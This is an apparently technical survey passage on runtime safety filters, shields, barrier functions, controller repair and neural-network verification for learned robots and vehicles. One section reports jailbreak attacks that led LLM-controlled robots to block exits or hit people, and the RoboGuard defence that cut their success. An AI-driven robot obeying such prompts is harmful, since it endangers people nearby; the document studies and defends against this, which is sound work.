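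*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) also allows for noisy sensors. Its shield multiplies the controller's probability of choosing each action by the probability that the action is safe, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a controller accelerates with probability 0.8 and brakes with probability 0.2, and the probability of being safe is 0.1 for accelerating and 0.99 for braking. The shield lowers the probability of accelerating from 80% to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.198), or about 29%. A shield that blocked the riskier action would lower it to zero.

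### Control barrier functions

Motors and steering take commands from a continuous range, so a filter for them can't go through a list. The most widely used method is the control barrier function, a function h of the machine's state that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The filter requires that

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant chosen by the engineer. Far from the edge, h may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all.

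For a robot approaching a wall, let h be the distance to the wall and v the commanded approach speed. Then dh/dt = −v, and the condition becomes v ≤ αh. With α = 0.5 per second, the robot may approach at up to 5 m/s when it is 10 m away, so the filter reduces a command of 8 m/s to 5 m/s and leaves a command of 4 m/s unchanged. At 4 m from the wall, the limit is 2 m/s. A robot that always moves at the limit halves its remaining distance about every 1.4 seconds and never reaches the wall.

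When the command u has several parts, the filter picks the permitted command closest to the learned controller's:

minimise ‖u − u_learned‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

This formulation is associated with *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), a standard reference by Ames, Coogan and colleagues. For many machines the condition is linear in u, so the problem is a quadratic program, which ordinary software solves in milliseconds or less.

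The wall example assumes that the robot reaches the commanded speed instantly. To follow the limit v = αh, the robot must decelerate at α²h, which is 2.5 m/s² at 10 m. If it is moving at 5 m/s at that distance and its brakes can manage only 1 m/s², it needs 5²/(2 × 1) = 12.5 m to stop, so it hits the wall at about 2.2 m/s even though the filter approved every command.

The mismatch between the formula and the machine's braking ability grows with distance. For a car that brakes at 5 m/s², the same formula allows 30 m/s at 60 m from the wall, but stopping from that speed takes 90 m. For maximum braking b, the limit v = αh leaves enough room to stop only up to a distance of 2b/α², which is 40 m for the car and 8 m for the robot.

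The remedy is to include braking in h. If h is the distance left over after full braking, d − v²/(2b) for a wall at distance d, and the filter limits acceleration as well as speed, the robot may travel at most about 4.5 m/s when it is 10 m from the wall. The braking-distance rule uses the same reasoning. The motors must always be able to satisfy the condition on h, because otherwise the filter can reach a state where no available command satisfies it. Finding a suitable function takes one line of algebra for a single wall, but it is the hard part of the method for an arm with seven joints or a walking robot.

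### Planning ahead, or computing everything in advance

A predictive safety filter avoids the search for such a function by looking for an escape plan in every control cycle. Wabersich and Zeilinger developed the method for learned controllers, and *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) cites its later use in racing. The filter solves

minimise ‖u₀ − u_learned‖² subject to xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ) for n steps

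with every state and command within its limits, and with the last state in a set where the machine can safely stay, such as standing still. It sends out only u₀ and plans afresh in the next cycle. If the software then finds no solution in time, the machine carries on with the rest of the previous plan, much as in Black-Box Simplex. The difference is that a predictive filter can adjust the first command to make a plan possible, whereas Black-Box Simplex accepts or rejects the command as it stands.

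Braking limits now enter through f, so nobody has to derive a formula for them. However, the filter must optimise over n commands in every cycle, which may be slow or fail if the motion is strongly nonlinear. A short plan reduces computing time but restricts the machine. If the robot with the weak brakes must be able to stop within a three-second plan, it can never exceed 3 m/s, even in an empty hall.

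Hamilton-Jacobi reachability moves the work to before deployment. It assigns each state x a value V(x), the closest the machine would ever come to harm if the controller did its best from then on and the disturbances did their worst:

V(x) = max over control strategies, min over disturbances, min over time, of the distance to harm

The states where V is positive make up the largest safe set any controller could achieve, so a filter based on V isn't needlessly strict. In operation, the filter only looks up V and how it changes with the state.

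The table quickly becomes too large to fill in as variables are added. With 100 grid points per variable, the example of the robot and the wall, which has two variables (distance and speed), needs 10,000 entries. Six variables need a trillion, and a humanoid robot has dozens. As *Human-AI Safety* (2024) notes, many numerical tools with formal guarantees traditionally could not handle such systems, and researchers have since turned to learned approximations. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) learns a value function directly from camera and laser data and deploys it on a Unitree G1 humanoid.

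Training a filter can be quick. In the robot-hand study, a different kind of filter, a network that adds small corrections to a finished controller's actions, took about four hours to train. But a learned filter is itself a neural network, so it can't serve as a trusted model unless someone bounds its errors.

### Robots that follow instructions in words

Since 2025, much of this work has focused on robots controlled by large language models or related networks. These robots accept almost any instruction, so engineers can't list the dangerous situations in advance. Instead, a person or a system has to determine at run time what counts as an obstacle or a forbidden act.

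RoboGuard, which Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) describe in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, uses a second language model to apply general safety rules to the robot's surroundings. An engineer writes the rules in plain language, such as not harming anyone. The second model receives these rules and the robot's map of nearby places and objects, but not the user's messages, so that a malicious user can't manipulate it. It translates the rules into temporal logic for those surroundings, for example that the robot must not go to the region where a person is standing. Conventional software then checks the planner's proposed actions against the resulting formula and, if they violate it, replaces the plan with a compliant one.

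The researchers tried to make a robot do seven harmful things, including blocking an emergency exit and running into a person. They ran 210 trials per type of attack, using ten wordings of each request in three types of simulated environment. Prompts optimised to defeat the planner's own safeguards succeeded in 92.3% of trials without RoboGuard and in 2.3% with it. An attacker who could see RoboGuard's internal state succeeded in 5.2%. The robot still completed all the harmless tasks. On a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard stopped all 35 harmful requests, all of which had succeeded without it.

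Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the final plan always satisfies the formula, but not that the formula is right. The failures occurred because the formula was wrong. In some trials, for instance, the second model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon. When the researchers stopped it from reasoning step by step, the share of attacks that succeeded in one set of environments rose from 4.3% to 12.8%.

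The second model is also slow. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) found that RoboGuard added an average of 7.59 seconds per task, while a system that only matches fixed rules added almost none. That delay may be acceptable before a robot sets off, but not when a child runs in front of it. A plan also leaves out much of what the robot will do, since "go to the kitchen" doesn't specify the route. *GARV* (2026) therefore checks all the routes a planned action permits and returns either a certificate or a route that breaks the rules.

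Barrier functions work on single movements. Several groups have added them to vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements of a robot arm. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents one such system, AEGIS. A vision-language model names the object most likely to be in the way, and other software finds it in the camera images and encloses it in an ellipsoid. A second ellipsoid encloses the gripper, and h is the gap between the two. A quadratic program adjusts each command in 0.356 milliseconds.

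Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS on 1,600 simulated tasks with added obstacles. With it, the share of runs without a collision rose from 17.1% to 68.9%, and the share of completed tasks from 57.8% to 67.5%, partly because the arm no longer hid its target by knocking things over. Their theorem rules out gripper collisions if the ellipsoids contain the gripper and the obstacle. Nearly a third of runs still had collisions, which the researchers attribute to perception errors and to the filter not protecting the rest of the arm.

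AEGIS also locates the obstacle only once, at the start. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added obstacles that move during the task. On average across four groups of tasks, the arm collided in 76% of runs with no filter and in 71% with a filter that kept the obstacle's initial position, so the outdated filter prevented few collisions. Their system, KNOWS, tracks every object and reduced the collision rate to 27%.

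KNOWS identifies the object the arm is supposed to touch from the learned controller's internal attention, the weights that show which parts of the image the network is using. This takes under a millisecond, but it makes the filter depend on the network it is guarding. If the network attends to the wrong object, the filter may stop treating that object as an obstacle. When the signal is unclear, KNOWS treats everything as an obstacle. Park and colleagues describe their barrier as a practical margin, not a formal certificate.

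*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal and Raghunathan, 2026) extended the protection to the wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids. Across six kinds of obstacle motion in simulation, the share of runs in which the obstacle was disturbed fell from 65.62% to 27.27%. Even a shift of just over a millimetre counted as a disturbance. A real arm touched the obstacle in 11 of 16 runs without the filter and in 3 of 16 with it.

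Some collisions would remain even with better cameras. In one of the six conditions, the arm disturbed the obstacle in 22.44% of runs when the filter relied on cameras, and in 18.43% when the filter had the obstacle's exact shape and motion. The filter predicts the arm's joint movements only approximately, and it doesn't account for how the obstacle moves between updates.

The two systems also differ when no command satisfies the barrier condition. KNOWS stops the arm, while Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter lets the original command run, so it gives no protection in those cases. For this reason, they present the reduction in collisions as an experimental result, without a guarantee.

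### Safe commands that defeat the task

A filter that chooses the safe command nearest to the controller's can leave a machine stuck. If a robot's goal lies directly behind a pillar and its controller keeps commanding "straight ahead", the nearest safe command is "straight ahead, but slower", never "sideways". The robot creeps up to the pillar and stays there. Every command was safe, but the robot has lost liveness because it will never reach its goal.

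Experiments with robot arms show a similar effect. With stationary obstacles, Agarwal and Raghunathan found that the share of runs in which the arm avoided the obstacle but didn't finish its task rose from 1.50% without the filter to 21.94% when it protected the wrist and forearm. The overall completion rate hardly changed, because failures involving a collision became rarer. The arm's controller, a pretrained network called π0.5, plans ten movements at a time and can't account for the filter's corrections until it plans again.

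A command can also make the task fail even though the filter leaves it unchanged. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) simulated a car that had to pass certain checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and reach its goal on a limited fuel budget. They then injected faults into the planner's commands that could make the car skip a checkpoint or use too much fuel on a detour, both of which can happen without the car coming near another vehicle.

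Monitors that checked only driving safety detected none of these faults. The car completed 44% of its missions both with no monitor and with a Simplex monitor. Tsai and Hariri's monitor simulates each command several steps ahead and rejects it if the car would become unsafe or unable to finish the mission. This raised completion to 73%, over 108 runs per method. The mission check is possible because the fuel budget acts as a deadline.

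Looking only one step ahead gave 52%, because by the time the monitor detected a problem, it was often too late for the mission to succeed. In all 30 runs that still failed, the monitor had intervened, but the fallback, which mostly kept the car in its lane and slowed it down, could not prevent the failure. The car also violated the driving-safety limits in 24 of these runs. Even a monitor that can detect when a mission is going to fail therefore needs a more capable fallback.

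### Training with the filter on

Learning by trial and error means making mistakes, so a real machine may need a filter while it learns. In a simulation by Alshiekh and colleagues, a car with a shield never crashed and learned faster than one without, which was still crashing at the end of training. Justified Speculative Control, which combines learning with formal proof, also restricts what a learner may try.

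However, the controller may come to depend on the shield. Suppose the controller proposes driving into a wall, the shield substitutes a turn, and the turn earns a reward. If the training software credits that reward to the original proposal, the controller learns to propose hitting the wall. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that penalising the proposal instead does not guarantee that the final controller has stopped proposing unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training in both cases.

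Penalties hurt performance in one of their grid worlds, where the only learner to find the best route was shielded, received no penalties, and gave the shield a ranking of three actions to choose from. An engineer may therefore have to choose between a controller that performs better and one that relies less on its shield.

The shield's substitutions can also invalidate the usual proofs that learning converges. Alshiekh and colleagues show that these proofs still hold if the learner can see the shield's state and the shield's rule for choosing substitutes never changes. *Probabilistic Logic Shields* also offers convergence guarantees for deep networks, because its shield adjusts the action probabilities smoothly and the training algorithm can account for the adjustment.

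Leaving the filter out of training causes the opposite problem. The network behind AEGIS was trained without one. When the filter steered the arm over an obstacle, the arm sometimes ended up higher than in almost any of the training examples, and the network then behaved erratically and failed to finish the task. With the filter on, the completion rate fell from 54.3% to 46.3% in the group of longest tasks, but rose in the other three groups. Hu and colleagues suggest adding training examples from the positions the filter pushes the arm into.

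## Replacing the learned controller with a repaired model or a readable program

Wrappers and filters don't change the learned controller, so they have to keep running alongside it. Engineers can instead change the controller until it passes formal verification, and then run it on its own. Some researchers repair a simple probabilistic model learned from driving data. Others train a network and then replace it with a decision tree or short program that behaves much like it, or keep the network and correct its behavior only in the situations where it fails.

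### Trusted machine learning

Researchers at SRI International and the University of Wisconsin-Madison called the repair of probabilistic models "trusted machine learning". *Trusted Machine Learning for Probabilistic Models* (Ghosh, Lincoln and colleagues) introduced it for Markov chains, and *Model, Data and Reward Repair* (Ghosh, Jha and colleagues) extended it to Markov decision processes. SRI International's patent, which goes back to a provisional application of June 2016, covers both and recommends repair over wrappers, mainly because wrappers take time while the machine runs.

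A Markov chain is a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from one to another, so the chances of what happens next depend only on the present state. In a Markov decision process, a controller also picks an action in each state, and the probabilities depend on both the state and the action.

Engineers write the requirement, φ, in probabilistic computation tree logic, which combines temporal logic with limits on probability. For example,

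P>0.8 [F reducedSpeed]

means that the car eventually (F) slows down with probability above 0.8. A program called a model checker calculates the probability from the model, so the answer doesn't depend on a sample of test drives.

If the learned model fails the check, there are three things to change:

- **Model repair** adds a matrix of corrections Z to the matrix P of transition probabilities: minimise Σ Zᵢⱼ² subject to P + Z satisfying φ. Each row of Z must sum to zero, and no transition may appear or vanish.
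- **Data repair** drops training examples: minimise the amount dropped, subject to the model trained on the remaining examples satisfying φ.
- **Reward repair** changes the weights θ in the reward: minimise |θ′ − θ| subject to the best policy under θ′ satisfying φ. (A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state.)

Ghosh and colleagues first train a model as usual and check whether it meets the requirement. If it fails, they try model repair or reward repair, depending on whether they want to change the probabilities or the reward. If the chosen repair has no solution, they try data repair, and if that fails, they report that they cannot satisfy the requirement. The patent adds a step before data repair, in which the software allows larger changes to the model.

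The patent also lets engineers accept a model whose "trust score" exceeds a threshold, and in one version the score is the percentage of requirements the model meets. With a threshold below 100%, a car could receive a "trusted" model that violates some of the requirements.

### The lane-change example

In the first paper, a car comes up behind a slower one. It can start moving left or right, or keep its lane and speed for the moment. It ends up in another lane or slows down in its own. Ghosh and colleagues learned the probabilities from simulated drives. The values below reproduce their published formula exactly.

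| Step | Learned | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| At first: starts moving left | 0.49 | 0.129 |
| At first: starts moving right | 0.49 | 0.129 |
| At first: keeps lane and speed | 0.02 | 0.742 |
| After starting left: completes the change | 0.89 | 0.830 |
| After starting left: slows down in its lane | 0.10 | 0.160 |
| After starting left: keeps lane and speed | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| After starting right: completes the change | 0.78 | 0.720 |
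| After starting right: slows down in its lane | 0.20 | 0.260 |
| After starting right: keeps lane and speed | 0.02 | 0.02 |

A car that keeps its lane and speed slows down at the next step with probability 0.9 and otherwise stays as it is, so it always slows down in the end. The learned probability of slowing down is therefore

0.49 × (0.10 + 0.01) + 0.49 × (0.20 + 0.02) + 0.02 = 0.1817

The chain already satisfies one sensible requirement, that the car should change lanes or slow down with probability above 0.99. To demonstrate model repair, Ghosh and colleagues required the car to slow down with probability above 0.8.

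Ordinary optimisation software can't handle a condition written in temporal logic. Parametric model checking turns the condition into a formula for the probability of meeting it, with the corrections as unknowns. It does this by removing intermediate states one at a time. If a state s leads back to itself with probability r, the route from a through s to b becomes a single step with probability P(a,s) × P(s,b)/(1 − r). For the state in which the car keeps its lane and speed, this gives 0.9/(1 − 0.1) = 1, as expected.

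There are two corrections here. The first, p, comes off the probability of starting to move left and also off that of starting to move right, and both amounts go to keeping lane and speed. The second, q, goes from completing a lane change to slowing down. The requirement becomes

0.0001(−20000pq + 16700p + 9800q + 1817) > 0.8

With p = q = 0, the left side equals the original probability, 0.1817. The solver minimised p² + q² and returned p = 0.3609 and q = 0.0601, which raise the probability to about 0.8.

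With these rounded values it is 0.7999, just short of the requirement. A repair that changes as little as possible always stops at the limit, so an engineer who wants a margin has to include it in the requirement. Even the smallest repair can change the car's behavior a lot. The repaired car starts changing lanes in 26% of cases, compared with 98% before.

Next, Ghosh and colleagues required the car to slow down with probability below 0.1. Their solver found no p and q that met this requirement. This failure must depend on the limits they set for the corrections, because the formula gives 0.0935 for p = 0 and q = −0.09. According to the patent, model repair succeeded when more of the probabilities could change.

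Data repair also succeeded. The patent's training set contains eight kinds of drive, each with a weight. The solver kept all the completed lane changes, kept 18% of the weight of the most common kind of drive that ended in slowing down, and removed almost all of four other kinds. In the model trained on the remaining data, the car's probability of slowing down was just under 0.1. When the solver was limited to dropping less than 20% of the data, it found no solution.

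### The overtaking example

The second paper applies reward repair to a car that has to overtake a van. The right lane has positions S0 to S4, and the left lane has S5 to S9 alongside them. The van is at S2, and the car starts at S0 and should finish at S4. At each position, the car can go forward, move left or move right.

An expert drives forward to S1, moves left to pass the van, and returns to the right lane at S3. From this demonstration, software infers a reward that would explain the expert's choices, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. The result is

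reward = 0.38 × lane + 0.29 × distance from danger + 1.21 × target reached

The best policy for this reward goes forward at S1 and hits the van. To repair it, Ghosh and colleagues looked for the smallest change in the weights that satisfies

Q(S1, left) > Q(S1, forward)

where Q is the total reward the car can expect after taking that action. The solver raised the weight on distance from danger from 0.29 to 0.39. The best policy then moves left at S1, and the collision disappears.

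A car that starts at S0 would have avoided the van even before the repair, because the learned policy moves left immediately and never reaches S1. The repair protects a car that gets to S1 in some other way. It was also easy to state because only one decision was wrong and the researchers knew which one.

For larger problems, the proposed method works with whole routes. It multiplies the probability of every route that breaks a rule by e^(−λ), which is almost zero for a large λ, rescales the probabilities, and then looks for a reward that fits them.

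### Changing the car or only its description

Whether a repair makes the machine safer depends on which probability in the model it changes. Some probabilities describe the controller's behavior, such as how often it selects the action of staying in lane. If engineers change one of these and install the repaired model, the car drives differently. Other probabilities describe the world, and changing those alters only the model.

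Suppose 5 of 100 recorded emergency stops end in a skid and the requirement allows at most 2%. Model repair could lower the skid probability in the model to 2%, and data repair could delete four of the five skids from the data. Both models would pass the check, but the real car would still skid in 5% of its emergency stops.

The lane-change chain mixes the two kinds of probability. Starting to move left is a decision, but a car that then slows down in its own lane may have done so because another car filled the gap. A controller can make the car slow down more often, but it may not be able to make it slow down in fewer than 10% of cases, because that requires more lane changes to succeed and other drivers may not leave room for them.

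In a Markov decision process, the policy describes the controller's decisions, and the transition probabilities mostly describe how the world responds to them. Model repair, as Ghosh and colleagues define it for these processes, changes the transition probabilities, which is legitimate only where those probabilities are settings of the machine.

The papers describe two guards against misuse. In model repair, engineers mark which transitions are controllable, and all other entries of Z stay at zero. They can also limit the size of each change. In data repair, they can mark examples as reliable, which the solver must then keep. Both guards depend on people marking the right transitions or examples, because the solver checks only whether dropping an example helps to satisfy φ, not whether the example is false.

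Ghosh and colleagues' data-repair example for a wireless sensor network shows the danger. Nodes in a three-by-three grid pass a message from one corner to the opposite one, and the requirement limits the expected number of attempts. To meet a limit of 40 attempts, model repair lowered the probabilities that nodes ignore a message by 0.045 and 0.04. This repair can work in the real network if engineers can program the nodes to ignore fewer messages.

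For a limit of 19, model repair failed and data repair took over. In the recordings, 40% of forwarding attempts had succeeded and 60% had failed. The solver multiplied the weight of the failures by 0.00001, so the retrained model's probability of success was

0.4/(0.4 + 0.6 × 0.00001) ≈ 0.99999

The model then satisfied the requirement. But Ghosh and colleagues give no evidence that the failed attempts were recording errors. If weak radio links caused them, the real network will keep losing messages, and the proof doesn't apply to it.

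Dropping data can be the right choice. If the controller learns by imitating demonstrations, removing the drivers who followed too closely changes what it learns to do. Removing corrupted measurements makes a model of the world more accurate, but engineers need evidence of corruption that is independent of the requirement. In *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items*, Zhang, Zhu and Wright get this evidence from a few examples that people have verified by hand. Their algorithm finds the smallest set of label changes that makes the trained model correct on those examples.

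Reward repair largely avoids the problem because a reward specifies what engineers want and doesn't describe the world. The resulting policy's safety still depends on how accurate the transition probabilities are.

### Decision trees and short programs

A chain with seven states is easy to check but much too coarse to steer a car. Policy extraction is the search for a simpler controller that behaves nearly the same as a network that already performs well.

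VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama published in 2018, turns a trained network into a decision tree. Each branch compares one measurement with a threshold, such as whether a pole leans more than two degrees to the right, and each endpoint gives a command. A person can follow the path to any command, at least in a small tree.

Trees are also convenient for proofs because their thresholds cut the space of possible states into boxes, and a tree gives the same command everywhere in a box. To check a tree by reachability analysis, software cuts the set of starting states at the thresholds and applies the equations of motion to each piece, using that piece's command. It then encloses the results in new boxes and repeats the process for the next step. If no box touches a forbidden state, the tree is safe for the number of steps checked.

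Bastani and colleagues tested VIPER on CartPole, a standard simulation in which a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright. They proved that their tree was safe for the first 10 steps, or a fifth of a second. In *VESPA* (2026), König, Marton and colleagues tried to extend such proofs to 200 steps. They trained three trees with VIPER and three with SYMPOL, a 2025 method that trains a tree directly by reinforcement learning. All six averaged at least 490 out of 500.

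All six passed the check for 10 steps, but none passed it for 200. One tree with a nearly perfect score passed for only 27 steps. A failed check doesn't prove a tree is unsafe, because the enclosing boxes include some states the cart can never reach. But for two of the VIPER trees, the researchers found actual runs that failed before step 200. One of these trees failed from only 12 of 100 million random starting states, so a test of 1,000 runs would have about one chance in 8,000 of revealing the problem.

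VESPA repairs such trees. When the check finds a violation, the software traces it back several steps, to states from which the tree may still recover. It then trains the tree further, starting half of the practice runs from those states. On CartPole, this raised the average number of steps proved safe from 63.8 to at least 92.7. The same amount of ordinary training raised it to at least 85.2. No tree reached 200, mostly because the checking software ran out of memory.

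The longer proofs came with worse performance. The average score fell from 496 to 423, or to 477 with ordinary training. König and colleagues think this is probably because their practice runs stopped at step 200, while the score counts 500 steps.

Results were better on a second standard problem, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The car had to reach the top within 200 steps from every starting position, which none of the original trees could do. After repair, the proof succeeded in 53 of 60 runs, compared with 46 of 60 for ordinary training, and the average score rose from 84 to 92. This problem has only two state variables, position and speed, whereas CartPole has four.

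Other researchers use program synthesis to extract a short program from the network. An engineer supplies a template with some numbers left blank, and software fills them in so that the program imitates the network. A proof tool then looks for an invariant, a set of states that the machine never leaves while the program controls it.

The balancing machine from the discussion of Simplex obeys dx/dt = x + u, where x is the tilt and the push u is between −1 and 1. Suppose the template is u = −kx, cut off at the motor's limits, and k = 0.8 imitates the network best. The tilt then obeys dx/dt = 0.2x, so it keeps growing and no useful invariant exists. A machine that starts at a tilt of 0.5 passes the point of no return at 1 after about 3.5 seconds.

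The software therefore has to choose a larger k. For any k above 1, dx/dt = (1 − k)x until the motor reaches its limit, and x − 1 beyond that (for a tilt to the right). In both cases, the machine moves back towards upright from every tilt below 1. So the set of tilts below 1 is an invariant, and this proof, unlike the 10-step proof for CartPole, has no time limit. However, the program now imitates the network slightly less closely.

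König and colleagues describe a 2020 method by Anderson and colleagues that combines the two kinds of controller. It alternates between training a network and improving a symbolic program that software can verify. The program then serves as a shield for the network, so both have to stay on the machine.

Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, point out that extracted trees, though readable in principle, are often too large for people to follow. Their software tries one simplification at a time, reruns the tree, and keeps the change if performance isn't meaningfully worse. If a simplification changes any command the tree gives, an earlier safety proof no longer holds, so engineers have to repeat it on the pruned tree.

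### Correcting a network's answers

Some networks perform too well to replace with a decision tree. Training such a network further on the cases it gets wrong can correct its errors, but it can also spoil answers that were right before. Provable repair looks for a correction that is guaranteed to fix a given set of cases and changes as little else as possible.

Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output zero if their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. As long as the same units are active, the whole network is a linear formula. Changing a weight alters this formula, but it can also change which units are active, so the effect of a correction is hard to calculate.

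*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) uses two copies of the network to separate a weight's effect on which units are active from its direct effect on the output. The first copy stays fixed and determines which units are active, while the software corrects weights in a single layer of the second. The output then changes in proportion to the corrections, so linear programming can find the smallest repair for that layer or prove that none exists. To repair an entire region of inputs, the software needs to consider only the corners of the pieces on which the network is linear, because a linear formula takes its largest and smallest values at corners.

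Sotoudeh and Thakur tested the method on a network from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. The network uses five measurements of the other aircraft's position and motion to choose one of five pieces of advice, such as which way to turn. It was known to violate one safety property. They repaired it on ten two-dimensional slices of the five-dimensional input space in 21 seconds.

The repaired network gives safe advice at every point of the ten slices. The researchers also tested it on 5,466 other inputs where the original network had been wrong, and it was right on 5,176 of them. The remaining 290 lie outside the ten slices, where the guarantee doesn't apply. On another 5,466 inputs where the original had been right, the repaired network made no mistakes. Further training instead of repair left 216 of the old errors, but it introduced 650 new ones and had not finished after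 78 minutes.

*Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (Fu and Li, 2021) leaves the original network unchanged and adds a small patch network to its output. In the paper's introductory example, the output must lie between 0 and 2, but the input (0.9, 0.9) produces 2.6. In the region around that input, the network computes 3x₁ + x₂ − 1. The patch adds −½x₁ − ½x₂, which lowers the output to 1.7 and keeps it at or below 2 throughout the region. However, it also lowers the output to −0.3 at one corner, which is below the minimum of 0, so a complete repair of this example would need a different correction. A second part of the patch switches the correction off a short distance outside the region.

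Fu and Li applied this to a simplified collision-avoidance network with three inputs. The network should have advised a strong right turn whenever another aircraft was close and approaching from the left, but it did not in 87 regions. The patch fixed all of them, and accuracy on the training data fell only from 97.9% to 97.8%. With Sotoudeh and Thakur's method, it fell to 85.6%. But each patched region added about 66 parameters on average, so patching 87 regions would add more than 5,700 parameters to the original 3,000 or so.

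### Correcting a controller over many steps

Both methods assume that someone knows the right answer for each situation. For a moving machine, there may not be one, such as when a car is already too close to a wall to stop. In that case, the mistake to correct is one the controller made several steps earlier.

*AUTOREPAIR* (Lyu, Song and colleagues, 2023) searches individual runs for the mistake that led to a safety violation. If a car gets within 5 metres of the car in front, for example, it looks for a small change in the commands, such as braking sooner, that would have kept them at least 5 metres apart. It then retrains the network with the corrected run. The method reduced safety violations in tests on simulated industrial systems, but it doesn't prove that the retrained controller is safe.

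Retraining can also break what used to work. Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023), in *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works*, give the example of a care robot that reaches a patient's bed in time from everywhere except the kitchen. A repair that fixes the trip from the kitchen might make the robot late from the living room. Their software divides the starting states into regions, changes the network's weights at random, and rejects changes that would harm regions where the controller had already been proven to work. Afterwards, a verifier checks all the regions again.

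In two simulations, the regions that had passed before the repair still passed afterward. The software repaired 81.4% of the failed regions for an underwater vehicle but only 23.5% for the car in the valley. Lu and colleagues try to repair as many regions as possible because a single network may not be able to succeed from every starting state.

Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, go further and build the repair out of the failed proof. They use a type of network that converts exactly into a digital circuit. It divides the possible states into a large number of small cells and gives one command for each. Their method, ReachECO, works as follows:

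1. Compute every cell the machine could reach, one step at a time.
2. If a command could lead to a crash, look for a safer command in that cell.
3. If there is none, go back one step and look for a safe sequence of commands from there.
4. Choose one command for every cell so that all the corrections work together, staying close to the original controller.
5. Repeat the check from the first step that the corrections affect.

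Kresse and colleagues prove that every controller ReachECO certifies is safe under their model of the machine, and that its search for a repair always ends. If the search tries all possible commands, it also finds a repair if there is one that their approximate calculation can confirm.

They repaired five cruise controllers, and a proof then showed that all five would stay safe indefinitely. When the repair software was given only the rule that collisions are forbidden, the repair took 19 seconds on average and changed 12.6% of the commands. When it was also given the states from which a collision is unavoidable, the repair took 2 seconds and changed 8.2%. Retraining the same type of controller until it could be proved safe changed about 97%. The repairs also raised the average reward from 2,434 to 3,861.

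The proof assumes that the car in front drives at constant speed. The braking-distance rule allows for it braking hard at any moment, so a gap that is safe for these controllers under the proof's assumption may be far too short on a real road. ReachECO met the researchers' requirements, but a repair can't account for behavior that the model leaves out, such as the car in front braking.

In a second test, a simulated car had to avoid an obstacle on its way to a goal. The original controller had no accidents in 1,000 runs, but the proof failed. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, after which the proof succeeded. The car almost never visited some of these cells in the test runs. Kresse and colleagues can't tell whether those cells contained rare but real dangers or whether the approximate calculation only made them look dangerous.

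In a third test, on spacecraft docking, ReachECO certified all three controllers. For the one with the most unsafe behaviour, it changed 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total. All three test problems have only a few state variables, and each additional variable makes the calculation much harder. Kresse and colleagues consider this the most important obstacle to using the method on more complex machines.

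## Proving the neural network itself safe

Engineers can also leave a trained network unchanged and prove, before deployment, that it meets a safety requirement. A program called a verifier attempts the proof. The proof has to cover every input in a continuous region, and a network may have millions of weights.

### What a verifier computes

Engineers give the verifier a network, a region of inputs and a condition on the outputs. The verifier searches the region for a counterexample, an input whose output breaks the condition. It finds one, proves that none exists, or runs out of time. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but proving that none exists is hard.

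Take a network with one input x and two ReLU units, which turn negative inputs into zero:

a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(−x), y = a + b

Suppose x is a car's offset from the middle of its lane, between −1 and 1 metre, and y is how much the car should slow down, in m/s. Engineers want to prove that y never exceeds 1.2.

The simplest method, interval bounds, tracks the smallest and largest possible value of each unit separately. Here a and b each lie between 0 and 1, so the method gives a range of 0 to 2 for y, which is too loose for the proof. The network computes |x|, which is never more than 1. When a is 1, for example, x is 1 and b is 0. The interval method doesn't account for this connection between a and b.

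The verifier can prove the requirement by splitting the region at 0. For x between 0 and 1, b is always 0 and a is at most 1, so y is at most 1. The same reasoning works for x between −1 and 0. Splitting at 0.5 helps less, because the part from −1 to 0.5 still gives a bound of 0.5 + 1 = 1.5.

A better method bounds each unit with straight lines instead of fixed numbers. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never rises above (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) never rises above (1 − x)/2. These two bounds add up to 1, which proves the requirement without any split. But lines overestimate too. At x = 0, for example, the first line allows ReLU(x) to be as high as 0.5, although its actual value is 0. In a network with many layers, these overestimates accumulate, and the verifier has to split after all.

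A unit needs a split only if its input can be positive at some points in the region and negative at others. If n units are like that, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive units, which is 1,024 for ten units and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300. Within each combination the network is linear, so ordinary linear programming can handle it. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. Practical verifiers depend on ruling out most combinations without checking them one by one.

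### Reluplex and the ACAS Xu networks

Before Reluplex, specialised verifiers could handle perhaps 10 to 20 hidden units. Katz and colleagues got to 300 by extending the simplex method, the standard algorithm for linear programming. Reluplex gives each ReLU two variables, one for the value going in and one for the value coming out, and lets them disagree for a while:

1. It picks values that satisfy the network's linear equations.
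2. If a variable is outside its permitted range, it moves the variable back.
3. If a ReLU's two variables disagree, it corrects one of them, which may push some other variable out of range.
4. If it has corrected the same ReLU five times, it splits the problem into an active and an inactive case.
5. It stops when everything fits, which gives a counterexample, or when every case has led to a contradiction, which gives a proof.

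It also keeps narrowing the range of each variable. After it had split about 10% of the ReLUs, the narrower ranges often determined whether each remaining ReLU was active or inactive.

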